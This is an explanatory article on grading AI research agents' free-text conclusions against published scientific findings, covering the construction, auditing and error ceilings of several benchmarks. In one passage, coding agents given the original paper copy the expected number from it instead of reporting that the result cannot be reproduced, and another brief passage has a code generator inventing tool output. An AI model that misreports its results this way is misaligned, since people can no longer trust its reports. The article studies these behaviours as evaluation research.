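# Grading free-text answers from AI research agents against published scientific findings

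## What is graded, and why free text is hard to grade

An AI research agent is a language model that plans an analysis, writes and runs code on a dataset over many steps, and states a conclusion. Several benchmarks test such agents against published science. Their designers take a finding from a study, give the agent the data behind it and an open question, and compare the agent's written conclusion with the finding. A second language model, the judge, usually makes the comparison, because written conclusions vary too much for a simple program to grade and there are too many for experts to grade.

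*HEUREKABENCH* (Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić, 2026) describes the agent's work as a loop in which the agent drafts a plan, writes code for the next step, reads the output or error message, and revises the plan. One complete attempt at a question is a run, and runs can be long. In *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on whole computational-biology studies, attempts took an average of 6.8 hours and cost an average of $43. The judge in HeurekaBench is given only the short answer at the end of the run.

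In HeurekaBench, Panigrahi and colleagues write each task as a triplet (D, Q, A). D is the dataset, which in single-cell biology is typically a table of how active each gene is in each cell, with notes on each cell's patient and treatment. Q is the research question. A is the reference answer, drawn from peer-reviewed papers whose results human reviewers could reproduce. The agent receives D and Q, and the grader keeps A.

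One HeurekaBench question asks how the proportions of different cell states change after chemotherapy in high-risk neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer of immature nerve cells. According to the reference answer, two populations of adrenergic tumour cells (labelled "baseline" and "proliferating") shrink, while three others (calcium, dopaminergic and an intermediate state called Interm-OXPHOS) grow. Mesenchymal tumour cells are a small minority in most samples, but some samples contain many of them, "with significant post-therapy changes". A grader can check the five stated directions of change, but the remark about mesenchymal cells gives no direction, so almost any claim about them might satisfy it. The labels also make grading harder, because an agent that groups the cells itself may find the same shift under other names, or split one population into two, unless the dataset already includes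 the labels.

### An invented example

In a simpler, invented case, a study takes tissue samples from patients before and after treatment with an anti-inflammatory drug, and the question is how the tissue changes. The reference answer contains four atomic facts. An atomic fact is the smallest statement that a grader can check by itself.

| | Reference answer | Agent's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fact 1 | Inflammatory macrophages make up a smaller share of cells | They fall from 18% to 7% of cells |
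| Fact 2 | Regulatory T cells make up a larger share of cells | (no mention) |
| Fact 3 | Fibroblasts express less collagen | They probably express less collagen, as is typical after such treatment |
| Fact 4 | Endothelial cells make up a larger share of cells | They rise from 9% to 14% of cells |
| First extra finding | (no mention) | B cells rise from 2% to 5% of cells |
| Second extra finding | (no mention) | Mast cells express more stress-response genes |

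The agent's answer doesn't contradict the reference and states half of it, with numbers, but a grader who wants the complete conclusion will fail it. The agent may have hedged on collagen because the signal in the data was weak, or it may have repeated textbook knowledge without looking at the data. The reference answer doesn't show whether the researchers missed the B cells and mast cells, left them out for lack of space, or checked them and found nothing.

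### Three kinds of grader

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) defines grading as deciding whether a model's response R belongs to A_Q, the set of all correct answers to question Q. If the set has one member, a program can compare two strings. If the answers are mathematical expressions, the rules of algebra can often show that two of them are equivalent. For an answer in ordinary language, the set contains every paraphrase of every correct answer, so nobody can list all its members. This yes-or-no definition also doesn't account for partly correct responses like the invented answer, which gets part of the reference right, omits part of it and adds something the reference doesn't cover.

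**A program** costs almost nothing per answer and returns the same result every time, but its questions take more work to write. Koch and colleagues chose grading by program for BixBench3 to avoid the ambiguity that sometimes comes with rubrics (written lists of criteria or score levels). Their program compares the agent's output tables with those of the original study, so each prompt has to prescribe the method. Without that guidance, an agent could pick a different but scientifically valid method and score badly because its table had another format or scale. That would be a false reject (a right answer that the grader fails). The benchmark therefore measures how well agents carry out a specified analysis, not whether they can choose one. The best average score on Edison Scientific's leaderboard for BixBench3 was 0.523 in October 2026.

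**A human expert** can see past wording and format, but grading takes time. Chandak and colleagues' graders spent more than a minute on each short answer, even with the reference in front of them. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) found in *PaperBench* that an expert could need tens of hours to grade one attempt at replicating a machine-learning paper, and *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) gives a similar figure for a financial research report. A paragraph of biology is closer to a short answer than to either of these, but the grading has to be repeated for each new model. *ScienceArena* (2026), a benchmark of science olympiad problems, treats experts as the strongest graders but acknowledges that they cannot regrade every model update, so it uses them to validate the problems and calibrate a judge.

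**A judge** reads the agent's answer, normally alongside the reference, and assigns the grade. In 2025 Starace and colleagues put the cost at about $66 per submission, but their judge had to check whole code repositories against long rubrics. Short checks are far cheaper. *Autorubric* (2026) reports $130.06 for 5,586 judgments on single criteria, a little over two cents each. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language-model judges cost between $0.37 and $4.11 per thousand pairs of a response and a criterion. Even at *Autorubric*'s rate, checking the four facts of the invented example would cost about nine cents, compared with $43 for the run. The reason to avoid a judge is usually its mistakes rather than its cost. These include false accepts (wrong answers that it passes), and somebody has to find out how many mistakes it makes.

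A single benchmark can mix these graders. BixBench, a widely used set of bioinformatics questions, assigns each question a verifier that matches a string, checks a numerical range or calls a language model (*PersonaScienceBench*, 2026). An overall accuracy figure then averages over graders that tend to make quite different errors.

### Why not multiple choice?

Multiple choice removes the grading problem by shrinking A_Q to a single permitted option. It also changes the task from producing a correct answer to telling it apart from a few wrong ones. To test how much this matters, Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model on the answer options alone, without the questions. It picked the right option 83% of the time on the second version of TruthfulQA, which has two options per question, and 41% of the time on MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark with ten options, where chance is 10%.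 A better classifier might find more patterns in the options, so these figures are lower bounds on the accuracy possible without the questions. They show that a model that sees the question could rely on such patterns, but don't prove that it does.

The same researchers compared multiple-choice grades with true grades for free answers to the same mathematics problems. Agreement was only 0.26, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and 85% of the errors were false accepts. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, removing the options lowered accuracy by more than 20 points and changed the ranking of several models. However, many exam questions need their options to show what sort of answer the examiner wants, and the researchers had to discard more than half of their questions because the text alone did not determine a unique answer. Their results cover only questions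 with one short correct answer, which are much easier to grade than a conclusion made of several facts.

Panigrahi and colleagues mainly use open questions to test research agents, partly because research seldom comes with a list of alternatives. They use multiple choice only as a quick proxy during development. They also saw agents eliminate multiple-choice options using known literature, which defeats the purpose of supplying a dataset.

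BixBench allows a direct comparison because it poses the same questions in three formats. *Announcing BixBench* (Rodriques, Mitchener and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 296 questions attached to 53 analysis scenarios. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the formats with the question of what percentage of the genes with altered activity in one bacterial strain also have altered activity in another.

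- In the open format, the agent reports a figure of its own, such as 42.5%, and a judge marks it right or wrong against an expert's solution.
- In multiple choice with refusal, the possible answers include an option such as "insufficient information".
- In multiple choice without refusal, that option disappears and only substantive answers remain.

Under the original protocol for the multiple-choice format, a second language model reads the agent's answer and its executed code and selects the matching option. Weidener and colleagues simplified this step by withholding the code. Their agent scored 48.8% in the open format, 55.1% in multiple choice with a refusal option and 64.4% without one. The agent had finished its analysis and written its answer before the options were used, so better science cannot explain the rise of nearly 16 points. Presumably some wrong figures were closer to the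 correct option than to any other, and the second model guessed correctly on some non-answers once it could not refuse.

With a refusal option, scores also depend on an agent's willingness to commit to an answer. In the first BixBench tests, in early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did worse than random guessing when they could refuse, because they refused so often. Without the option, they did slightly better than random. In the open format, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 17% and GPT-4o 9%. The DeepAutonomy Team's *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) gives a much higher score of 82.4% on open questions (169 of 205), but on a later version of the benchmark with fewer questions, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable.

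It is unclear whether research agents rank differently on open questions than on multiple-choice ones. Panigrahi and colleagues ran three biology agents on 22 open questions, which a judge scored from 1 to 5, and on 18 multiple-choice questions. BixBench-Agent, which was developed alongside BixBench, averaged 2.34 to Biomni's 2.31 on the open questions but scored 44% to Biomni's 50% on multiple choice. The open-question gap adds up to less than one point across all 22 questions, and the multiple-choice gap is eight right answers against nine. In the same paper, repeated runs of Biomni on the full set of 50 open questions gave averages with a spread of 0.02 to 0.06, depending on the underlying model. The two agents are therefore best regarded as tied in both formats. The third agent, CellVoyager, came last in both.

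A second experiment gives better evidence. The researchers kept Biomni fixed and swapped the language model inside it. On the open questions, the agent averaged 1.68 with GPT-4o and 1.47 with the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. On 50 multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-32B led by eleven questions, scoring 40% to GPT-4o's 18%. Part of this reversal comes from how the answers were scored. Some questions have more than one correct option, and the two models found almost the same share of the correct options (about 59%), but GPT-4o also selected more wrong ones. Multiple-choice results therefore depend on scoring decisions too, and those decisions can be enough to change how models rank.

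### Controlled answers

One option between prose and multiple choice is to ask only questions with objective answers. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) argues that a published conclusion rests on one scientist's subjective choices, and that in noisy biological data, small differences in those choices can lead to opposite conclusions. Its 99 questions are instead about verifiable properties of the data, such as which gene the experimenters disabled or which organ the cells came from. This makes grading much easier, but an agent can name the disabled gene without having to say what the experiment shows.

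*scBench-Long* (Diks, Yang and colleagues, 2026) grades scientific conclusions but restricts the language in which agents state them. In each of its 21 single-cell biology tasks, the agent may analyse the data however it likes, but it must submit its conclusion as a structured form, using a fixed vocabulary of cell states, regulator genes and directions of change. A program passes or fails the form as a whole, accepting listed synonyms and rejecting any answer that is biologically incompatible with the target. The vocabulary includes tempting wrong entries, as well as labels for caution that let an agent record that the data show an association without showing a cause. One task, about tumour cells found attached to immune cells, depended on such caution, and no system passed it.

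In the mid-2026 results, the best system passed only 16 of 63 runs, and all 17 systems together passed 125 of 1,068. A pass-or-fail grade on the whole form hides much partial progress, so Diks and colleagues also had judges score the intermediate steps, and all but two runs earned some credit. These scores had a correlation of only 0.29 with passing, and the researchers use them for diagnosis, not as the benchmark's result. They acknowledge that their program necessarily penalises some valid claims they had not anticipated.

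For the invented example, such a form would include an entry for regulatory T cells. The agent could hardly overlook them, so the form would give away part of the answer. The agent would also have to replace its hedge on collagen with "lower", "higher" or "unchanged". The form would have no entry for the B cells or mast cells.

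## Turning a published finding into a question and a reference answer

Benchmark builders usually choose a paper, extract its findings, rerun the analysis behind each one, keep those that reproduce, and then write the questions and reference answers. Panigrahi and colleagues divided this work between language models and human reviewers for HeurekaBench. Majumder, Surana and colleagues (2024) did it by hand for 264 *DiscoveryBench* tasks in six fields, including sociology, economics and biology. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) drew their *FIRE-Bench* tasks from machine-learning papers, mostly about how language models behave, so agents have to design and run experiments as well as analyse the results.

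### Choosing papers

Panigrahi and colleagues started with 22 papers from *Nature* and *Cell* journals, all published in 2024 or 2025 with open code and data. They chose recent papers partly because models are less likely to have memorised them.

Majumder and colleagues looked for papers in two ways. In the "data-first" approach, they began with well-known public datasets, such as the US National Longitudinal Surveys, and looked for papers that used them and described the analysis in enough detail to repeat. This limited them to popular datasets, so they added a "code-first" approach, searching the research repository Zenodo for papers with computational notebooks attached.

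For FIRE-Bench, Wang, Bai and colleagues ran a keyword search over three machine-learning conferences and had a small language model pick out empirical studies of language-model behaviour. Two of the researchers then read about 50 candidates and kept 30. Each study had to use only public data and models, report a specific finding in a figure or table, and have core experiments that could run within 24 hours on modest hardware. The researchers did not rerun the experiments during selection, so the reference answers depend mainly on peer review for their reliability.

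### Extracting findings

The first of HeurekaBench's four modules, InsightExtractor, is a language model (GPT-4o) that reads a paper and lists ten findings in order of importance. For each finding, it writes a summary of one to three sentences and a short account of how the researchers reached it, and copies up to 15 supporting sentences from the paper. Reviewers can check the summary against the copied text. *RECLAIM* (2026), a benchmark on reproducing machine-learning papers, stores a shorter record, with the paper's central claim in one sentence and a quotation that supports it.

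InsightExtractor is instructed to exclude background knowledge, to extract conclusions that the researchers drew from their own data, and to favour findings that show cause and effect, are unexpected or combine several lines of evidence. The findings in a benchmark built this way will therefore be more striking than those in a typical results section.

To test InsightExtractor, Panigrahi and colleagues collected 50 pairs from FlyBase, a database of fruit-fly genes. Each pair was a paper and an expert's summary of one of its findings. The module produced a strongly related finding for 44 of the 50, a weakly related one for two, and nothing related for four. On 21 similar pairs from BixBench, the counts were 14, four and three. The module therefore usually finds what an expert would pick out, but only one of its ten findings had to match the expert's summary, and GPT-4o was also the judge.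 The test doesn't measure how many of the other findings were accurate.

### Rerunning the analysis

The other three modules, all running on Claude Sonnet 4, try to recover the analysis behind each finding. CodeDescriber writes a paragraph about every file in the paper's code repository. CodeMatcher compares the finding with these descriptions and returns up to five relevant files. CodeGenerator reads those files and writes a new Python workflow, recording which original files each step came from. Its instructions forbid any preprocessing that the original code didn't include.

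The researchers tested the two middle modules on InsightBench, a business-analytics benchmark whose findings come with workflows written by experts. They pooled the workflows for 50 findings into one repository of 215 files. The modules matched 158 files to the right finding and retrieved an average of 74.6% of the files each finding needed. Most real repositories should be easier to search, since 18 of the 22 papers had fewer than 100 code files. People also check the result, so a missed file is more likely to keep a good finding out of the benchmark than to let a bad one in.

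In that check, human reviewers run the generated code. They load the right dataset, translate gene identifiers into common names and adjust variable names to fit the data. They can also add supplementary files. They then compare the resulting figures or statistics with the supporting text and the rest of the paper, and keep the finding only if the results match.

The check matters because CodeGenerator has already seen the published result and could copy it. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that includes ten tasks with missing data or code, where the right response is to report that the result can't be reproduced. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex did so every time when they didn't have the original paper. When they did have it, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90%,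 because they tended to take the expected number from the text. A reviewer who looks only at the final output could miss such copying, so it makes sense to read the code too.

In *ConDABench*, Dutta, Gupta and colleagues (2025) hide the answer from the model that writes the code. A second model, the reviewer, is given the answer, compares it with the code's output and sends back hints until the two match or the attempts run out. But the hints can also leak the answer. Suppose the task is to find the average age in the department with the most faculty, and the code picks psychology when the correct department is history. If the reviewer names the right department, the first model can compute the average age in history without counting the faculty. The reviewer therefore has to check its feedback for leaks before sending it.

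Repeated attempts create another problem. In one example, an article reports a correlation of −0.1259 between the budgets and ratings of low-budget horror films, without defining "low-budget". The model tries different thresholds until one, $1 million, gives the published number. The match shows that the number can come from the data, but not that the article's author used that threshold. With enough choices left open, a model could probably match some wrong numbers too.

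### How many findings survive

Some benchmark builders skip the rerun. Wang, Danek and Sun (2025), in *BioDSA-1K*, had GPT-4o extract 1,029 hypotheses and their supporting evidence from the abstracts of more than 300 cancer studies, and describe no attempt to reproduce the results. This gave them about 20 times as many items as HeurekaBench has open questions. Benchmarks that check their findings lose many of them:

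| Benchmark | Starting material | Kept | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| HeurekaBench | 220 candidate findings from 22 papers | 41 findings from 13 papers | People ran code written by a model |
| DiscoveryBench, code-first route | 785 Zenodo records | 3 repositories | People replicated the analysis |
| ConDABench | 2,398 question-answer pairs | 1,420 pairs (59.2%) | A model compared the code's output with the answer |

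HeurekaBench lost more than four-fifths of its candidates, and nine papers contributed nothing. Panigrahi and colleagues give several reasons:

- Some papers didn't make clear which dataset lay behind a finding, and the code gave different results on the data that was available. One workflow, for example, needed measurements from bulk tissue when only single-cell data was public.
- Some workflows relied on labels for subgroups of cells that the public dataset didn't include.
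- Some findings were too generic to support a question, such as the statement that a study provides a valuable atlas of ageing muscle.
- Some findings depended on specialised tools, for instance for inferring how cells signal to each other, and CodeGenerator made up the use of these tools or their output.

The researchers turned some of the tool-dependent findings into a separate set of 12 questions on tool use. Its reference answers come from the same papers as the main set, but the reviewers had been unable to reproduce those answers.

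In DiscoveryBench, more than 85% of the Zenodo records had missing code, code that was hard to translate into Python, or data that wasn't open. DiscoveryBench shortlisted 14 repositories and kept three. The data-first route worked better, but each paper based on the National Longitudinal Surveys took 15 to 40 person-hours to replicate, and a biodiversity dataset that needed specialist knowledge took up to 90. About 30% of the replications failed. All the replicated survey papers entered the benchmark, but fewer than half of the papers on specialised datasets did.

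In ConDABench, most failures occurred because the article's statement drew on knowledge from outside the data or because the data had been updated since the article came out. Human experts found that about 7% of a sample of the items that passed the automatic check still needed correction.

None of these rates estimates how many published findings are false. Panigrahi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the findings they rejected could pass with the right additional information.

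*TruthInsightBench* (2026) objects to the whole approach, arguing that human effort grows with every dataset and every graded instance if people have to write and verify each answer. The hours spent on DiscoveryBench support the point about datasets. The point about graded instances is weaker, because a reference answer can be reused for any number of runs if a judge does the grading.

### Asking the parent question

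Wang, Bai and colleagues needed questions that were open enough to require experimental design but narrow enough to have a checkable answer. They used a language model to turn each paper into a research-problem tree. The root is the paper's broadest question, and the branches divide it into narrower ones. Each leaf is a specific experiment, with a dataset, a method and a measure of success, and corresponds to a figure, table or named result in the paper.

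To create a task, the researchers pick the leaf behind one of the paper's main results. The result at that leaf becomes the reference answer. They give the agent the question one level above, because an agent given the leaf itself would only have to carry out an experiment that somebody else had designed. The agent also receives the datasets and the measure of success, but not the original experimental design or the conclusion.

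One task comes from *Lost in the Middle*, a study of how language models use long inputs. The agent is given the question "How does model performance vary based on relevant information position in context?" The agent has to work out the experiment itself, which is to put the document containing the answer at different positions among other documents and measure accuracy at each one. The reference answer is that accuracy follows a U-shape, highest when the document is at the beginning or end and lowest when it is in the middle.

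In one run, an agent tested 20 positions with 200 questions each. The model answered correctly 53% of the time when the document was near the beginning, 43% in the middle and 45% near the end. The agent reported a mild rebound at the end but noted that its difference from the middle was not statistically significant. A more cautious agent might have left out the rebound and lost credit for half of the U-shape, even though its experiment was sound.

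Other tasks give the agent more of the original study's design. For a study of whether language models can correct their own mistakes, the instructions name two models, three datasets and the accuracy measure, and limit the agent to 300 calls per model. These details keep its results comparable with the paper's, but leave the agent fewer decisions to make.

The researchers checked the quality of the trees on five papers. Human annotators gave average scores of 4.8 to 5 out of 5 for qualities such as completeness and the absence of invented experiments. These scores are encouraging, but five papers are too few to show how often the extraction fails.

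Koch and colleagues also break each study into a graph of analyses for BixBench3. Their 20 tasks require 138 data files, of which 56 come directly from the raw data and 38 are at least three steps away from it.

### Wording the question

In HeurekaBench, a language model writes two open questions for each of the 41 validated findings, which makes 82 candidates. An automatic filter removes questions that models can answer without the data. Human reviewers then remove duplicates, invented content and questions about parts of a finding that nobody reproduced, such as a result that also relied on staining tissue in the laboratory. Fifty open questions remain.

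The model's instructions describe the task as setting an assignment for PhD students who have the dataset but not the article. Several rules in the instructions would suit most benchmarks of this kind.

**Each question should ask one thing.** The instructions forbid questions that join two parts with "and", because the second part often gives away the answer to the first, and an agent that answers only one part is hard to score. One FIRE-Bench question breaks this rule by asking whether language models handle multiple-choice questions robustly, what causes their vulnerability if they don't, and how to fix it. It also mentions the models' sensitivity to the position of the options, which is a large part of the answer.

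**The question should not name the method**, because choosing an analysis is part of what the benchmark is supposed to test. BixBench3 gives up testing that choice so that a program can grade the answers.

**Some questions reveal part of the answer**, even though the instructions forbid questions that merely rephrase the finding. One asks which inflammasome pathways (part of the immune system's alarm response) increase in heart inflammation after vaccination, so the agent already knows the direction of change. A FIRE-Bench question asks whether adding more model-written detail to simulated people systematically makes a simulated population less realistic, and an agent could guess "yes" without doing an experiment. BioDSA-1K goes further and gives the agent a complete hypothesis to label true, false or impossible to verify with the data. These labels are easy to grade, but they don't test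 whether the agent would have found the result by itself.

Majumder and colleagues have a more systematic way to decide what a question reveals. They describe each finding as a relationship between variables in a context, and hide one of the three. One of their findings is that socioeconomic status has a larger effect on completing a college degree for women (0.4995) than for men (0.4467). If they hide the relationship, the question is how the effect compares between the two groups. If they hide a variable, the question could be which background factor matters more for women than for men.

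A question's difficulty depends on which part of the finding it hides. Agents did better on DiscoveryBench when only the relationship was missing, because finding a missing variable or context means searching many more possibilities. Results from benchmarks that hide different parts are therefore hard to compare, even if their questions come from similar papers.

A question also needs to define any term the answer depends on. In the film example, an agent that picks $5 million as its threshold for "low-budget" may get a different correlation without making a mistake. Dutta and colleagues let the agent ask a simulated user, who knows the threshold from the supporting code. If the agent can't ask anyone, the definition should be in the question or in the notes that come with the data.

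### Writing the reference answer

HeurekaBench's instructions require the reference answer to state what the researchers found, without mentioning their methods or tools. An agent that reaches the same conclusion by a different method can still match that answer. Deciding how much detail to include is harder.

One HeurekaBench question asks what changes in cytokine expression appear in ageing muscle. (Cytokines are proteins that cells use to signal to each other.) The reference answer is that IL6 increases in several types of vascular and connective-tissue cells, while IGF1 decreases in fibroblasts. The question names neither protein, so a thorough agent might report a dozen other real changes and omit IGF1. But if the question named both, an agent guessing "up" or "down" for each would get both right a quarter of the time. One compromise would be to ask which cytokine increases in the largest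 number of vascular and connective-tissue cell types, after checking that the data gives a single clear answer.

Incomplete lists cause a related problem. A question in the tool-use set asks which signalling interactions between cells are specific to particular stages of limb development. The reference answer lists three pairs of molecules after the words "such as", so there are presumably more. If an agent names a fourth pair, the judge can't tell from the reference answer whether it is correct. Either the question should ask for a limited set, such as the three strongest interactions, or the reference answer should include the complete list.

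If a reference answer includes numbers, it should also indicate whether an agent has to match them or only the direction. Majumder and colleagues ask agents for the most specific hypothesis that the data supports, and the reference answer on college degrees gives both effects to four decimal places. A small difference in data cleaning could change the last digits without affecting the conclusion that the effect is larger for women.

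It also helps to divide the reference answer into atomic facts before any agent takes the test. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes grading rubrics that break a paper's main finding into "subdiscoveries". In FIRE-Bench, a language model extracts the separate claims from a reference text made up of a figure or table's caption and the relevant prose. An expert can review either kind of list once and finalize it, so that every agent is graded on the same number of facts.

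### What selection does to the sample

Requiring findings to reproduce makes the reference answers more trustworthy, but it also skews HeurekaBench towards findings that a short Python workflow can recover from a single public dataset. Three of the 13 papers supply 25 of the 50 open questions, and 17 questions come from two studies of ageing, one of human muscle and one of mouse ovaries. An agent that happens to handle those datasets well will gain a noticeable advantage.

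Majumder and colleagues left forecasting, simulation and some specialised models out of DiscoveryBench because of the time needed to replicate them. This excluded more papers from the natural and physical sciences than from the social sciences, and only two of the papers they used are in biology. FIRE-Bench's computing limits similarly exclude any finding that depends on training a large model.

HeurekaBench keeps a finding only if a language model, with access to the paper and its code, could write a nearly working analysis. This probably makes the questions easier for agents than a random sample of published findings would be. The agents don't get that help, but they often run on similar models and are likely to struggle with the same kinds of analysis. Removing questions that models can answer without the data makes the benchmark harder, and it is unclear which effect is larger.

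Alizadeh and colleagues built a benchmark of 221 tasks from 54 social-science papers. Except for a few tasks with missing material, they kept only results that were identical across three manual runs of the original code. They therefore describe their scores as conditional on complete, working materials, and rightly warn against reading them as estimates of how reproducible social science is.

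## When the reference answer is wrong or is one of several

An agent can do good science and still fail a question because the benchmark is at fault. HeurekaBench's reviewers rerun each analysis, which shows that a finding can come from the data, but some problems survive that check. In the invented study of an anti-inflammatory drug, the reference answer says that inflammatory macrophages make up a smaller share of cells after treatment. At least four things could be wrong with it:

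- The published finding could be false. The share fell by chance in a small group of patients, and a larger trial finds no change.
- The reference answer could misstate a sound finding. The paper reports a smaller share of immune cells, and the person writing the reference answer turned this into a share of all cells.
- The question could leave out a choice that the answer depends on. The researchers excluded patients who stopped taking the drug, and the question doesn't mention it.
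- Competent analysts could reach other answers. Two standard ways of grouping cells draw the boundary of "inflammatory" differently, and the share falls under one but not the other.

A false finding often does the least harm to the grade. An agent that analyses the original data well will find the same chance drop and will therefore pass. A false finding causes harm when someone reads the score as a measure of how often agents discover true things, or when the judge fails an agent for rightly saying the sample is too small. The other three faults all cause false rejects, but they need different repairs.

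### Auditing the questions

*BENCHGUARD* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) used language models to look for defects in two scientific benchmarks. For each task, the system gives a model the question, the reference program (the code that produces the reference answer), the grading script and a description of the software environment. The model works out what the question requires, then traces the reference program and the grading script line by line and looks for places where they disagree. It also looks for missing information, such as a threshold or choice of method, but should ignore anything an agent could find in the files, such as a column name. The model cites the code behind each defect and rates the defect's severity and its own confidence. A person then reviews the report.

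Tu and colleagues sort defects into four classes:

| Class | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The reference program computes the wrong thing | A wrong deforestation rate |
| Evaluation | The grading script rejects valid answers or checks the wrong thing | A mismatch between chemical names and structure codes |
| Instruction | The question is incomplete, contradictory or impossible | The wrong input file |
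| Environment | The software setup gets in the way | A missing package |

The first benchmark, ScienceAgentBench, has 102 data-analysis tasks. Its creators and nine subject experts had already checked them over several rounds, but the audit still found 12 defects, which the creators confirmed. Seven were in the instructions, four in the reference programs and one in a grading script. Some made a task impossible to solve. There could be more defects that the audit missed.

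BixBench provides a better test because people had already looked for problems independently. Phylo, a company, released BixBench-Verified-50, which contains 50 BixBench questions that domain experts had reviewed again. The experts revised 17 of them, and in four cases they changed the reference answer as well as the question. Tu and colleagues split these revisions into 24 issues, of which 21 were underspecified questions and three were errors in the reference answer or the program behind it. One error was counting the non-coding gene FAM138A as protein-coding.

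Five models together found 20 of the 24 issues for $14.38. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 13. The price doesn't include the experts' time to review the five models' 383 reports on the 50 questions, and many of those reports were duplicates. Keeping only the issues that at least three models found would cut the 20 to 11. The count of 20 may be slightly too high, because a language model decided whether each report matched an expert's issue and was told to lean towards a match when in doubt.

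A model's report of a problem may be correct even if it matches no expert revision. In one task, the reference program silently drops two samples that the question never mentions. All five models noticed this, which the experts had missed.

Three of the six researchers behind BenchGuard list Phylo as an affiliation, so the BixBench result compares their tool with a standard that Phylo released. This is less of a problem for the ScienceAgentBench result, because a different group created that benchmark and its members confirmed the defects.

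### Two hidden choices

One BixBench question asks for the correlation between gene length and mean expression (average activity) in protein-coding genes. The reference program first removes every gene with a total count below 10 across all samples. Analysts often remove such genes because their measurements are mostly noise, but the question doesn't mention a filter.

As a toy example, suppose four genes are 1, 2, 3 and 4 kilobases long, with mean expression of 0, 30, 20 and 10. The correlation between length and expression is +0.2 across all four genes, but it becomes −1 if the analyst removes the first gene because it is inactive. Real datasets have thousands of genes, so the change would usually be smaller, but it could easily exceed the tolerance of a grader that checks for a particular number. An agent that keeps every gene has followed the question as written.

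Another question compares gene expression between a disease group, labelled ASXL1, and controls. The question doesn't mention sex either, but the reference program includes it as a covariate, which means it estimates the effect of disease after allowing for average differences between men and women. If eight of ten patients but only two of ten controls were men, a gene active only in men would appear to be linked to the disease. Including sex would remove most of that difference. Even when the groups are balanced, the covariate changes how much variation the model leaves unexplained, so genes near the significance threshold can cross it and change the final count.

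In both cases, the experts rewrote the question and kept the reference answer. That seems right for the filter, because an agent has no reason to choose 10 over 5 or 20. Specifying the covariate is more debatable, because it removes a fair test of skill. If the data lists each person's sex and the groups are unbalanced, a good analyst should adjust for sex without being told.

Another option is to calculate the answer under each reasonable choice before releasing the question. If the answers agree, the question can leave that choice unspecified. If they differ only in size, the grader can accept a range or check only the direction. If they differ in direction, the question needs more detail or should be dropped.

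### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions in many subjects, is the best-known example of doubtful reference answers. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse audited its chemistry and biology questions and found that about 29% had answers that were incorrect or misleading when judged against the published literature, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and weren't required to check its accuracy fully.

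The benchmark's creators then ran their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports an expert disagreement rate of about 18%, which rose to 25% when a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. Part of the gap between the two audits therefore comes from how many experts have to object before a question is flagged.

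*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a revision of the whole set, published in February 2026. It kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Some revisions corrected the wording of the question, and a question could be marked uncertain because the reviewers lacked the expertise it needed, so these figures don't mean that almost three-quarters of the reference answers were wrong.

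The exam's creators probably made errors more common by keeping questions that leading models got wrong, because a correct answer is also marked wrong when the reference answer is wrong. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have wrong reference answers, and models solve 80% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 submissions, the filter keeps 190 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, raising the faulty share from 5% to about 21%. HeurekaBench's filter, which removes questions that models can answer without the data, could have the same effect, but weaker.

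### How wrong answers limit the score

If a share e of the reference answers is wrong, an agent that is always right will score about 1 − e. At the two error rates for Humanity's Last Exam, 18% and 29%, that score would be 82% and 71% on the audited subjects.

For an agent that makes mistakes, the expected score is:

S = (1 − e) × a + e × m

Here a is the agent's accuracy on questions with correct reference answers, and m is how often it matches the wrong ones. When answers are specific, such as a number or a gene name, m should be close to zero. An agent that scores 60% on a benchmark with 18% wrong reference answers would then have a true accuracy of about 73% (0.60 divided by 0.82). Measured differences between agents also shrink, so a true gap of 10 points would appear as 8.2.

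The value of m can be higher if the agent makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the reference answer, or has memorised the answers. A score well above 1 − e is therefore a warning sign, provided the estimate of e is good. On yes-or-no questions, m can be very high because an agent that answers wrongly will match the reference answer whenever the reference answer is also wrong.

Zhai and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Eight models gained an average of 7 to 10 percentage points on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points on questions where the original question or reference answer was wrong. If their accuracy on the other questions stayed the same, dividing the first gain by the second suggests that roughly a quarter of the questions were faulty. The gains could be partly artificial, because models helped to check the questions and suggest repairs, which may have made some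 of the new reference answers closer to what models tend to say.

When a conclusion contains several facts, the ceiling also depends on how the grader combines them. If each of the four facts in the invented example has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the ceiling is 95% for a grader that gives credit for each fact and about 81% for one that requires all four.

Underspecified questions also lower the ceiling, but by less, because an agent sometimes makes the same choice as the reference program. In the 50 re-reviewed BixBench questions, experts changed the reference answer in four and only the wording in 13. If the four original answers were wrong and a perfect agent made the expected choice in half of the 13, it would score about 79% on the original versions. The real ceiling is probably higher, since some edits only specified a format that the judge would have accepted anyway. Still,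 reported agent scores on BixBench's open questions now exceed 80%, so some of the remaining failures may well be due to flaws in the benchmark.

### When competent analysts disagree

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways of checking a result on the same data. A researcher can rerun the original code, rebuild the analysis from the paper's description, or test whether the result survives reasonable alternative choices. HeurekaBench's check is closest to rerunning the code, so it can't show how many other answers a careful analyst might reach.

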